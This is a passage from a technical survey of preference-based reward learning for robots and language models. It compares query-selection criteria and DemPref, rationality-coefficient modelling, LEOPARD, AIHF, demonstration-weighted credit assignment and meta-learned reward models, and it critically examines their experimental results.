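Palan and colleagues chose questions by volume removal, which looks for the query whose answer is expected to eliminate the most probability from the belief before rescaling. For a two-way query, this amounts to maximising

$$1 - P(q=\xi_1)^2 - P(q=\xi_2)^2,$$

where the probabilities are averages over the current belief. The score is highest, at 0.5, when both answers are equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues pointed out that two identical trajectories always reach this maximum, although the answer to such a query is worthless. In the example, the useful query about the cup and the vase scores 0.496, slightly less than showing the same trajectory twice.

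They replaced volume removal with information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights:

$$I(\omega;q) = H(q \mid Q,b) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q\mid \omega,Q)\big].$$

The first term is the entropy of the answer predicted from the current belief. The second is the entropy that would remain if the weights were known, which is high when the person finds the choice difficult. For two identical trajectories, both terms are one bit, so the gain is zero. For the query in the example, the terms are 0.99 and 0.69 bits, so the gain is 0.30 bits.

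The earlier question about merging at 24.9 or 25.1 mph fails in the same way. It halves the range of possible speeds, so the first term is a full bit, but the passenger has to guess, so the second term is nearly a full bit too. Asking about 20 or 30 mph splits the range at the same point, and most passengers would have a clear answer.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria on a simple mathematical system and three simulated tasks: Driver, a car on a highway; Tosser, a robot that throws an object into baskets; and Fetch, a robot arm that reaches for a goal. Across 100 random reward functions per task, learning was faster with information gain on all four. They also tested 15 people on Driver and Tosser and 12 on a physical Fetch robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each criterion in random order, without knowing which criterion had produced them. Participants found the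 information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On Driver and Tosser, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

Some close calls remain, so the researchers added an "about equal" option. It assumes that people notice a difference in reward only above some threshold $\delta$:

$$P(q=\xi_1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\delta + R(\xi_2) - R(\xi_1)\big)}.$$

The probability for $\xi_2$ has the same form, and "about equal" gets the remaining probability. With $\delta=1$, the value used in the experiments, the probability of "about equal" is 46% when the two rewards are the same and 4% when one is higher by 4. In simulation, including this option led to fewer wrong answers and faster learning. The "about equal" answers were themselves informative on Driver, Tosser and Fetch.

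Choosing queries by information gain can still waste questions on weights that hardly affect what the robot does. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) instead choose queries that make the remaining candidate rewards agree on something the designer cares about, such as how to rank trajectories. They report results up to 85% better than information gain when the learned reward has to work in a new setting. Their experiments started from an uninformative prior, so it is unclear how much of this advantage would remain once demonstrations have settled the main weights.

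### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost $c(Q)$ from each query's information gain to account for the time it takes to answer, and the program stops when the result is negative for every query. They prove that a longer series of queries would then not be worth its total cost either, because the answers overlap in the information they provide.

The proof covers only a series of questions fixed in advance. In practice, each question depends on the previous answer, and an answer can make a later question more informative, so the rule may sometimes stop too early. In simulations on four tasks, it stopped close to the best point, with costs tuned on 100 simulated users and tested on another 100. For real users, the designer would have to decide how many bits a minute of their time is worth.

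### Why demonstrations come first

Bıyık and colleagues also proved that a robot should collect demonstrations before asking questions. Write $D$ for the demonstrations, $q^*$ for the answers to questions chosen after seeing them, and $\tilde q$ for the answers to questions chosen without them. Then

$$I(\omega; D,q^*) = I(\omega;D) + I(\omega;q^*\mid D) \;\ge\; I(\omega;D) + I(\omega;\tilde q\mid D) = I(\omega;\tilde q,D).$$

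The demonstrations contribute the same amount whether they come before or after the questions, because the person would give the same ones either way. Questions chosen with knowledge of the demonstrations should be at least as informative as questions chosen without it, since the program could still pick the same ones.

The theorem assumes that people demonstrate according to the Boltzmann-rational model and that the demonstrations are passive, meaning the robot's questions don't influence them. It therefore doesn't cover a robot that can request a demonstration of something specific. Another limitation arises when the program asks more than one question, because DemPref picks each question for its immediate gain, and a series of individually best questions is not always the best series. The paper notes that choosing questions by information gain in this way has no performance guarantee.

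In simulation, most of the benefit came from having a demonstration at all, rather than from using it before the questions. With one perfect demonstration and 15 questions, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better than asking the questions first. The researchers used a single demonstration because the gap became very small with more. Omitting the demonstration was much worse, especially after only a few questions.

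### Savings in simulation

Palan and colleagues measured how much a demonstration reduced the number of queries needed on Driver, Fetch and Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. They compared the weights in the belief with the true weights using average cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The table shows how many queries the method needed without a demonstration to match its result with one demonstration and 10 queries.

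| Task | Queries with one demonstration | Queries without | Queries saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Lunar Lander | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Fetch | 10 | 20 | 10 |

One demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 answers, though under favourable conditions. An optimiser produced the demonstrations by maximising the true reward, which was a weighted sum of exactly the features the learner had, and the simulated answers followed the learner's assumed model of human choice.

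More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one on Lunar Lander, and better on Driver during the first 10 queries, but worse than one on Fetch. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce on Fetch, so extra ones concentrated the belief further from the truth. This can happen because the formula for the initial belief adds up the features of all demonstrations, so a repeated mistake counts as independent evidence each time. Three identical demonstrations have the same effect as one with three times the rationality coefficient. In the cup-and-vase example, three copies of the demonstration would reduce the belief in the third weight vector from 12% to 0.7%.

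Palan and colleagues also tested iterated correction, a way to get more from a poor demonstration. The first query includes the demonstration as a third option, and the person ranks all three. The top choice replaces the demonstration in the next query, so people always see at least one reasonable trajectory. On Driver, 10 queries with this method did as well as far more than 25 without it when the demonstration was poor, and as well as about 20 when it was good. Ranking three options is more work than choosing between two, so the method reduces effort by less than it reduces the number of queries.

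### What people thought of it

Fifteen people, six of them with some robotics experience, used DemPref to train a physical Fetch robot. The arm had to get close to a goal, avoid an obstacle and stay low. Each person trained the robot once with five demonstrations alone and once with a single demonstration and 15 queries. Palan and colleagues chose these numbers because they worked about equally well for a simulated user.

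In tests with real people, participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better than the robot trained on demonstrations alone, and they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. The robots trained on demonstrations alone often gave so much weight to avoiding the obstacle that they never reached for the goal when the obstacle was closer than it had been in training.

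However, people did not find DemPref easier to use. The program needed about 45 seconds to generate each query, or 11 minutes of waiting for 15 queries. One participant also found it hard to see what the comparisons were about. The study used volume removal, and Bıyık and colleagues later showed that information gain produces easier questions.

The study compared DemPref with demonstrations alone, not with queries alone, so it shows that queries can correct clumsy demonstrations but not that a demonstration reduces the number of queries needed. The evidence for that reduction comes entirely from simulation, where the demonstrations were much better than those people gave on the real robot.

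### Features and linear rewards

DemPref needs so few answers partly because the engineer has already narrowed the possible rewards by choosing the features. The tests described here used only three or four features per robot task. If people also care about something that no feature measures, such as how smoothly the arm moves, no set of weights can represent what they want, so the prior excludes the true reward.

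A weighted sum also strongly restricts which preferences the reward can express. Someone may want the arm to stay at least 30 centimetres from the vase and not care how much further away it is. A weight on distance would keep rewarding the arm for moving further away, unless the engineer builds the 30-centimetre limit into the feature.

Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, explains that a belief over many parameters is hard to learn in practice, which restricts the Bayesian approach to simple rewards. Gaussian processes, a statistical method for learning flexible curves from little data, can learn more complex rewards from comparisons, but Bıyık and colleagues warn that adding demonstrations to them may not be straightforward. The neural reward models used for Atari don't need hand-chosen features, but they needed at least a thousand labels, while DemPref used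 a few dozen.

### When demonstrators are worse than assumed

The rationality coefficient $\beta^D$ determines how strongly a demonstration shifts the program's belief about the reward. Bıyık and colleagues set it by hand, at 0.02 for most experiments and 0.2 for perfect simulated demonstrations. The right value depends on the scale of the features, so these numbers mean little by themselves. Suppose the person in the cup-and-vase example cares only about the vase but steers the arm badly. After the demonstration, the belief in the true weights is 21% if $\beta^D$ is 0.5, 12% if it is 1, and 3% if it is 2.

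Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating this rationality coefficient does far more damage than underestimating it. If a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed coefficient rises, whereas if they make no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any coefficient. They therefore recommend erring on the low side without a good estimate.

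A low coefficient can't account for every error people make, because some errors are systematic. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study suggesting that people want their autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they drive themselves, a difference that random noise can't describe. Ghosal and colleagues simulated several systematic biases on a grid of coloured squares, where each colour has its own reward. For demonstrators who were both short-sighted and too focused on extreme rewards, using a default coefficient of 1 lost 37% of the achievable reward, measured against random behaviour. Fitting the coefficient to the demonstrator reduced the loss to 11%, and a perfect model of the biases reduced it to 5%. Fitting the coefficient did not help for demonstrators who were too optimistic about outcomes.

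Fitting a person's rationality also takes effort. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known reward to act on and measured how closely they followed it. In simulation, this calibration took 20 responses for each type of feedback, while learning the unknown reward took only five. For a single task, calibration could easily require more answers than a demonstration saves. It would make more sense for someone who teaches a robot many tasks, if their rationality stays about the same across them.

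Ghosal and colleagues also criticise starting with demonstrations and then asking for comparisons, citing DemPref as an example. A demonstration is more informative than a comparison when people are very rational, but less informative when they are very noisy, even if they are equally noisy at both. A noisy demonstrator can pick any of many trajectories, most of which reveal little, while a well-chosen comparison offers only two options, both informative.

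This is compatible with the theorem about order, because Bıyık and colleagues showed when to use demonstrations that are available anyway, while Ghosal and colleagues asked which kind of feedback to request next. In the study by Ghosal and colleagues, seven people gave demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls. Letting the program choose between demonstrations and comparisons worked much better with fitted coefficients than with the default coefficient for both types of feedback. Neither analysis counts the time people need to give each type of feedback, and counting it would often further favor comparisons.

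*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most Bayesian methods still require the designer to supply a value for the coefficient. Its experiments show that the effect of a wrong value also depends on the number of demonstrations. For comparisons between language-model outputs, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets the coefficient vary with context, so that answers likely to reflect a bias count for less.

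### Trusting a demonstration only in part

A demonstrator can be more careful about some features of a task than others. For example, someone carrying a knife through a kitchen may steer well clear of the stove but give little thought to their distance from other people. A single coefficient can't capture this difference because it sets one level of trust for the whole demonstration. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, argue that DemPref's initial belief therefore inherits the errors on neglected features, and the robot uses its first queries to correct them.

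Their method divides the features into three groups. It uses patterns in the demonstrations to detect which features the person neglected, and a language model to identify features irrelevant to the task. The initial belief about the reward weights keeps what the demonstrations showed about the remaining features, is flat for the neglected ones, and is concentrated near zero for the irrelevant ones. Choosing questions by information gain then automatically favours the neglected features, because most of the uncertainty is there.

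In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, Merker and colleagues compared this with the standard approach, which, like DemPref, combines the demonstrations with a uniform prior. Averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the corrected belief scored 13.0% higher after five queries and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries. Aiming queries at the neglected features without correcting the belief worked less well.

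Twelve people then answered 10 queries per task, with and without the corrected belief. In some conditions, the program also named the neglected feature and asked them to focus on it. Both changes improved the learned reward, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. Being told what to focus on made the queries easier to answer, though some participants disliked judging one feature in isolation. In simulation, focusing on a single neglected feature helped at first but later made the results worse, because the answers no longer contained information about how to balance that feature against the others.

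An obvious alternative is to ask for another demonstration that concentrates on the neglected features. The three researchers had tried this in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). They gave the second set of demonstrations its own rationality coefficients because people had been told what to focus on. Participants rated the physical demand of guiding the arm by hand at 31.7 on average, compared with 3.8 for answering queries, but the difference in overall workload was not significant.

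The user study gave the program the correct list of neglected features, so it did not test the detection step. In simulation, that step sometimes labeled a well-demonstrated feature as neglected. The method then discarded good information about that feature and performed worse until it had enough answers to make up for the loss.

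## Fitting demonstrations and comparisons together: LEOPARD and related methods

The Atari agents and DemPref both learn from demonstrations first and comparisons second. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* criticises this order because training on comparisons may make the reward model forget what only the demonstrations showed. Suppose the demonstrations show a spacecraft landing gently, but the agent can so far only hover. Every comparison is then between two ways of hovering. Fitting the answers changes the network's weights, and nothing in the training ensures that landing still gets a high reward. The agent may also explore too little during the demonstration stage to make use of the demonstrations. It is also unclear where a two-stage method should use other information people could provide, such as a ranking of the demonstrations or recordings of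 failed attempts.

The criticism applies more to neural networks than to DemPref, which the paper also cites. DemPref multiplies the probabilities from demonstrations and answers into one belief, so the demonstrations keep influencing that belief as answers are added. The paper's own method, LEOPARD (Learning Estimated Objectives from Preferences And Ranked Demonstrations), does something similar for neural reward models by fitting all the feedback together every time it updates the reward.

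### From choices to orderings

LEOPARD builds on *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), which treats every kind of feedback as a person's choice from a set of options. A grounding function translates each option into robot behaviour, and the probability that the person chooses an option follows the Boltzmann-rational model used in DemPref.

In a comparison, the person's options are the two trajectories shown. With an off switch, the options are to press it, which corresponds to a trajectory in which the robot stops at that moment, or to do nothing, which corresponds to whatever the robot was about to do. Each kind of feedback yields a probability, so the learner can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities.

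Demonstrations are harder to handle because the options are all the trajectories the person could have demonstrated, and DemPref had to leave out the sum over them. Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner, which can't see this set of options, may assume the wrong set and infer a worse reward. For example, someone steering a robot arm from a keyboard could not have produced most of the smooth trajectories in the set the learner assumes.

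LEOPARD replaces this set with the trajectories it already has, both the recordings and the agent's own behaviour. It expresses feedback as partial orderings, which rank some trajectories above others but can leave some pairs uncompared. Each preference label is an ordering of two segments. Good demonstrations rank above everything the agent does, and failed ones rank below it. If someone has ranked the demonstrations, that ranking is added to the same ordering. The automatic labels in Atari also ranked demonstrations above the agent's segments, but only in the initial batch, whereas LEOPARD extends this to all the agent's later behaviour.

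For each trajectory $\tau_i$ and each ordering $<_j$, the model gives the probability that a person would choose $\tau_i$ over everything ranked below it:

$$P(<_j \mid \tau_i) = \frac{e^{\beta_j R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta_j R(\tau_i)} + \sum_{\tau_k <_j \tau_i} e^{\beta_j R(\tau_k)}}.$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the rationality coefficient for that feedback. The likelihood of all the feedback is the product of these terms. The loss is the negative logarithm of this likelihood plus a penalty on abrupt changes in reward from one step to the next. For a preference label, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

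Suppose the data contain one good demonstration, two attempts by the agent and one failed demonstration, and the reward model currently gives them total rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the term for the good demonstration is $e^3/(e^3+e^2+e^1+e^0)$, or 64%.

| Trajectory | Reward | Ranked above | Probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good demonstration | 3 | all three others | 64% | 0.44 |
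| Agent's first attempt | 2 | failed demonstration | 88% | 0.13 |
| Agent's second attempt | 1 | failed demonstration | 73% | 0.31 |
| Failed demonstration | 0 | nothing | 100% | 0 |

### What a loss below log 2 guarantees

If the total loss is below $\log 2$, or about 0.69, the reward model agrees with every ordering in the feedback. If it gave the worse trajectory in any pair at least as much reward as the better one, the denominator of the better trajectory's term would be at least twice the numerator. The probability would then be at most one half, so that term alone would add at least $\log 2$ to the loss. No other term can be negative, so the total would also be at least $\log 2$.

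More generally, a loss of at most $\epsilon$ guarantees that each better trajectory leads each worse one by more than

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log(e^{\epsilon}-1).$$

With $\beta = 1$ and a loss of 0.1, the lead is at least 2.25. The converse of this guarantee does not hold. The rewards in the table respect every ordering, but their losses add up to 0.88, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is also hard to reach with realistic data. With 256 preference labels, the average loss per label would have to be below 0.0027, which means predicting each answer with about 99.7% confidence. Two opposite answers about the same pair add at least 1.39 to the total loss, which is enough to exceed the threshold. The guarantee covers only trajectories in the data, so the model could still assign a high reward to bad behaviour that the agent has not tried yet.

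A simpler loss than LEOPARD's would require only that the demonstrations as a group have higher reward than the agent's behaviour. Suppose a person demonstrates behaviours B and C and ranks C higher, while the agent currently does A. A reward model that gives C 5, B 0 and A 1 has a simpler loss of just 0.02, because C's high reward makes up for B's low one. But if the agent has to learn B before it can learn C, it will stay at A, which has higher reward than B. LEOPARD penalises this reward model more heavily because its loss has a separate term for B, which alone adds 1.31.

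### Experiments on four tasks

The experiments used Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner; the four-legged Ant; Lunar Lander; and Cliff Walking, a small grid with a cliff between the start and the goal. A scripted teacher answered the preference queries and made random errors, more often when the two segments had similar rewards. Agents trained on the true reward supplied the good demonstrations, and agents trained on its negative supplied the failed ones. LEOPARD alternated eight times between fitting the reward and training the agent, and each setup ran with 16 random seeds.

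One baseline was the two-stage approach, which learns a reward from the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning and then fine-tunes it on preferences. The other, from *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences*, adds a preference loss to adversarial imitation. In adversarial imitation, a classifier learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that the classifier classifies as a demonstration. The table shows the final scores, using each baseline's best training setting.

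| Task | Labels and demonstrations | LEOPARD | Two stages | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 256 and 4 | 5,650 | 1,540 | 25 |
| Cliff Walking | 64 and 2 | 670 | 1 | −172 |
| Lunar Lander | 256 and 4 | −140 | −1,720 | −684 |
| Ant | 512 and 4 | 2,630 | −766 | 150 |

LEOPARD beat the baselines by a wide margin on every task, but the baselines may have been weak. Inverse reinforcement learning with eight demonstrations and no labels scored 1,790 on Half Cheetah and 1,780 on Ant, better than the two-stage version with four demonstrations and hundreds of labels. Forgetting or a poorly tuned second stage could explain this. The adversarial baseline lacked the original method's exploration phase and its way of choosing queries. The Cliff Walking scores exclude runs in which the agent kept falling off the cliff, which removed 2 of 16 runs for LEOPARD and 7 of 16 for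 the two-stage version.

### Varying the mix under a fixed budget

A second set of experiments used only LEOPARD and varied the type of feedback. The researchers first found how many labels alone, or how many good demonstrations alone, gave moderate results. They then replaced a fraction of one type's budget with the same fraction of the other's. On Half Cheetah, 512 labels counted as equal to eight demonstrations, so the mixed budget was 256 labels and four demonstrations.

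| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Labels and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and failed demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Mixing labels with good demonstrations did not clearly beat good demonstrations alone on any task. The gains on Half Cheetah and Cliff Walking and the loss on Ant are all smaller than the combined standard errors, and on Lunar Lander the mix did worse. The mix did far better than labels alone on Cliff Walking, where labels alone scored −252, about what an agent gets by never reaching the goal. It probably also beat labels alone on Ant. The mix is therefore a reasonable choice when it is unclear in advance which type of feedback will suit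 the task, but these results give little evidence that combining labels and demonstrations works better than using the better of the two alone.

Replacing half of the good demonstrations with failed ones cut the score on Half Cheetah by more than 40% and on Ant by three quarters. The failed demonstrations came from agents trying to do as badly as possible, so they probably contained little that a half-competent agent still needed to learn. Failed attempts by people who came close to succeeding might be more useful. The replacement raised the score only on Cliff Walking, where falling is an obvious and serious mistake. The paper's text says the mix of all three types did best there, but its table lists a score of 514 for that mix and 883 for the two kinds of demonstration together.

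The budgets are equal only in how well LEOPARD learns from them. On Half Cheetah, one demonstration counts as 64 labels, which would take a person three to five minutes at the answering speed in the 2017 experiments. On Ant, it counts as 128. If recording a usable demonstration takes longer than giving the equivalent number of labels, the sets with more demonstrations take more human time.

### When the agent is better than the demonstrator

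LEOPARD assumes that a good demonstration is better than anything the agent will ever do. Suppose a demonstration is worth 3 under the true reward and the agent has learned to earn 5. Even an exactly correct reward model would assign the demonstration a probability of only 12%, adding 2.1 to the loss. With 100 agent trajectories worth 5 in the data, it would add 6.6. Training reduces this loss by raising the demonstration's reward or lowering the reward of the agent's better behaviour, and the pressure to do so grows as more good behaviour enters the data.

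Preference labels cannot correct the mistake directly, because LEOPARD takes both segments of each query from the agent's own behaviour. A reward model could fit all the labels and still rank the demonstrations highest because of some incidental trait, such as the demonstrator's gait. Including demonstrations in some queries, as Palan and colleagues did with iterated correction, would let people say when the agent has become better than the demonstrations.

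Despite this problem, LEOPARD's agent seems to have outperformed its demonstrators on Half Cheetah. It averaged 5,020 from demonstrations alone, while the demonstrators' plotted scores stay below about 3,500. Ranking the demonstrations may have helped, because a reward model can learn from the ranking that faster is better and extend this to speeds that no demonstrator reached. Brown and colleagues relied on the same effect in Atari games. A harder test would be a task whose best strategy differs in kind from the demonstrator's, as tunneling does in Breakout.

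The assumption can also be wrong about failed demonstrations. On Cliff Walking, the agent's attempts were often as bad as the failed demonstrations, so the researchers stopped assuming that the agent's attempts were better and kept only the assumptions about good demonstrations.

A safer claim is that a demonstration is better than random behaviour. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations. They report that pairing demonstrations with random behaviour worked better than pairing them with other imperfect attempts. Their reward models were trained on 10,000 segments per type of feedback and then stayed fixed, so the result may not carry over to LEOPARD's handful of demonstrations. With so few, the reward model may need comparisons against the improving agent to learn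 more than the difference between moving well and moving randomly.

### AIHF: reward and policy trained together

Developers commonly train language models in stages as well. The model imitates written demonstrations, a reward model learns from preferences, and reinforcement learning then improves the language model on that reward. The reward model never sees the demonstrations. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, replace this with a joint objective they call AIHF (Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback):

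$$\max_\theta \; w_1 L_1(\pi_\theta) + L_2(R_\theta), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi L_3(\pi; R_\theta).$$

$L_2$ measures how well the reward $R_\theta$ explains the preference labels, and $L_1$ measures how probable the demonstrations are under $\pi_\theta$, the best policy for that reward. $L_3$ is the policy's reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point, and $w_1$ sets the weight of the demonstrations. The gradient of $L_1$ has a simple form:

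$$\nabla_\theta L_1 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

Each update raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the policy's output. These two changes cancel once the policy behaves like the demonstrator, so AIHF does not require demonstrations to keep a higher reward than the policy's output. But if the policy moves beyond the demonstrator, $L_1$ pulls it back, and only the preference labels can counter that pull.

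Li and colleagues use an example with two equally good answers to show how training in stages can misuse data. Of 100 demonstrations, 50 give each answer, while ten comparisons happen to favour the first answer six to four. The staged method starts from 50%, applies a reward based only on the ten comparisons, and then gives the first answer 60% of the time. The joint method pools the evidence and gives the first answer $(50+6)/(100+10)$, or 51%, of the time. The staged method also exaggerates a preference that both sources share. If both favour the first answer 60 to 40, the staged policy gives it 69% of the time, because the method adds the two rewards together, while the joint policy gives it 60% of the time.

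In 2024 they tested AIHF on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, using a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. A separate reward model scored the results. With 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 preference labels, the staged method scored 0.71 and AIHF scored 1.17. With 10,000 labels, the scores were 0.90 and 1.19. AIHF did better with 5,000 labels than the staged method did with 10,000. But the demonstrations were answers that people had already preferred in earlier comparisons, so both methods also relied on 10,000 human judgements that the label counts leave out.

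The gain was smaller on a model with seven billion parameters, trained with 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 labels. AIHF averaged 64.8% on six standard benchmarks, compared with 63.2% for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The AIHF reward model picked the better answer 72.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for one trained on preferences alone. Its lead came from questions about reasoning, and the model was slightly worse at judging chat.

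AIHF also did better than the staged method on three simulated robots, using 10,000 demonstrations and 20,000 comparisons. The comparisons covered only low- and medium-quality behaviour, so a reward model trained on them had little information about how to improve a policy that already imitated good demonstrations. Because it used so many comparisons, the experiment tests whether AIHF can make up for their poor quality rather than whether it can reduce the number needed.

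### Using a demonstration to assign credit

A preference label says which segment is better but not which of its steps made the difference. The Bradley–Terry loss can be low even if the reward model spreads the credit almost evenly over a segment, since only the totals matter. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a demonstration to decide where the credit should go. For each step $t$ of a labelled segment, their program searches the demonstration for the most similar combination of state and action. If $d_t$ is the distance to it, the step gets the weight

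$$w_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(-d_{t'}/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour the closest steps. The Bradley–Terry model then uses the weighted sum $\sum_t w_t\,\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ in place of the plain total. With $\tau = 0.7$, the best value in the experiments, three steps at distances 0, 1 and 2 get weights of 77%, 18% and 4%.

This is a much weaker assumption than LEOPARD's. The label alone determines which segment is better, and the demonstration affects only how much weight each step gets. Adding the same amount to every step's distance from the demonstration leaves the weights unchanged, so a segment isn't penalized for being far from the demonstration overall. The weights can still be misleading if the robot solves the task differently, because the steps closest to the demonstration may then be unimportant.

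Gao and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot-arm tasks with one demonstration and 100 or 200 scripted labels. All training used a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The table gives success rates averaged over the eight tasks.

| Method | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain preference learning, no demonstration | 45% | 42% |
| Best other method without a demonstration | 54% | 56% |
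| Imitate the demonstration, then learn from labels | 42% | 41% |
| Pretrain the reward on the demonstration, then use labels | 30% | 31% |
| Add automatic labels that favour the demonstration | 47% | 45% |
| Weight the steps by similarity to the demonstration | 62% | 69% |

One demonstration used in this way helped more than 100 extra labels. Using it in a separate first stage didn't help, which supports LEOPARD's criticism, though a single recording is very little data for pretraining. The automatic labels assume that a demonstration always wins its comparison, which can hurt performance. On a lever-pulling task, plain preference learning with 100 labels succeeded 98% of the time, and adding automatic labels reduced this to 66%. The researchers suspect that the automatic and real labels contradicted each other.

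The weighting made no real difference to lever-pulling, where the plain method was already near its limit. On a sideways handle-pulling task, a method that learns from ranked lists of segments did better without any demonstration, by 61% to 53% with 100 labels. Combining the weights with that method made both worse.

Experienced annotators also gave 200 labels on each of two tasks. With these labels, the weighted method succeeded 70% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole and 56% at closing a box, compared with 64% and 41% with the same number of scripted labels. Gao and colleagues suggest that people judge a segment by a few decisive moments, which the weights are well suited to identifying. A scripted teacher adds up the reward of every step, so experiments that use one may understate how much this use of a demonstration helps.

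## Reward models pretrained on earlier tasks or poor-quality data

Besides demonstrations of the desired task, engineers often have data from earlier tasks or from agents that failed. This data can also train a reward model before anyone answers a query. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used data from related tasks. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used recordings of random movement.

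### Starting weights that adapt quickly

A reward model for opening windows is wrong for opening doors, but much of it should carry over, because in both tasks the arm has to reach an object and move it. Hejna and Sadigh look for starting weights from which a few labels lead to a good reward model for any task in the family. They use model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML. For $N$ earlier tasks with labelled comparisons $\mathcal{D}_1,\dots,\mathcal{D}_N$, its update is

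$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta\,\nabla_\psi \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(\psi - \alpha\nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi,\mathcal{D}_i),\ \mathcal{D}_i\big).$$

Here $\psi$ denotes the reward model's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The inner expression takes a practice step on task $i$, as if someone had just supplied labels for it. The outer update then changes the starting weights to lower the loss after that step.

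Ordinary pretraining lowers the loss before any such step, so it can lead to a very different starting point from MAML's. Suppose a reward model has a single weight, whose right value is 0 for task A and 1 for task B. Both losses are quadratic, but B's is much flatter, so one gradient step closes 90% of the distance to the right value on A and only 10% on B. Ordinary pretraining on both tasks settles at 0.1, because an error of the same size raises the loss more on A. One step from there leaves the weight 0.01 from the right value for A but 0.81 from it for B. MAML starts at 0.9, and one step leaves the weight 0.09 from the right value on either task.

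On a new task, the program runs the usual preference loop, except that whenever new labels arrive, it resets the reward model to the starting weights and fits it again to all the labels collected so far. Hejna and Sadigh also tried training the same model continuously, without resets. This generally worked better than PEBBLE, which uses no earlier data, but not as well as resetting.

### A twentieth of the queries, after 1.5 million labels

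The main experiments used Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. For pretraining, Hejna and Sadigh used ten tasks, with 25 variations of each (such as different object positions) and 6,000 comparisons per variation. They then tested the method on six other tasks with a scripted teacher. The budget was 200 queries for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole.

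With these budgets, the method matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on every task except pressing the button. PEBBLE did not learn a useful policy with the same budgets and needed about 20 times as many labels to perform comparably. On three of the tasks, the pretrained method did nearly as well with half its budget. The comparison left out PEBBLE's exploration phase, which Hejna and Sadigh had found made little difference on robot-arm tasks.

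The pretraining used 1.5 million labels, all from a script that compared true rewards. At three to five seconds per label, people would need 1,250 to 2,080 hours to give that many. Across the six new tasks, the pretrained reward model used 4,900 labels and PEBBLE was given 98,000, a saving of about 15,500 per task. If a pretraining label takes as much effort as a new one, it would take about 97 new tasks to save as many labels as the pretraining used. A smaller pretraining set might have been enough, which would lower that number.

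Labelling takes no extra human work if the earlier tasks already have reward functions, but somebody had to write those functions. The recordings also came largely from scripted policies that could already do the tasks. Hejna and Sadigh suggest producing labels without a reward function by preferring the behaviour of a policy trained for the task to that of policies trained for other tasks, but their experiments did not use this method.

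The method also worked on a simulated running robot that had to reach 1.5 metres per second. After pretraining on ten other speeds, with 40,000 scripted labels for each, the method needed about 100 queries, while PEBBLE still fell far short with 1,000.

### Answers from people

The method needed so few queries that Hejna and Sadigh could also use human answers. An expert who knew the method and the benchmarks trained agents on four tasks, with 36 to 100 queries each. For each task, four agents trained in parallel, two with each method, and the expert reached the last query in 22 minutes to an hour.

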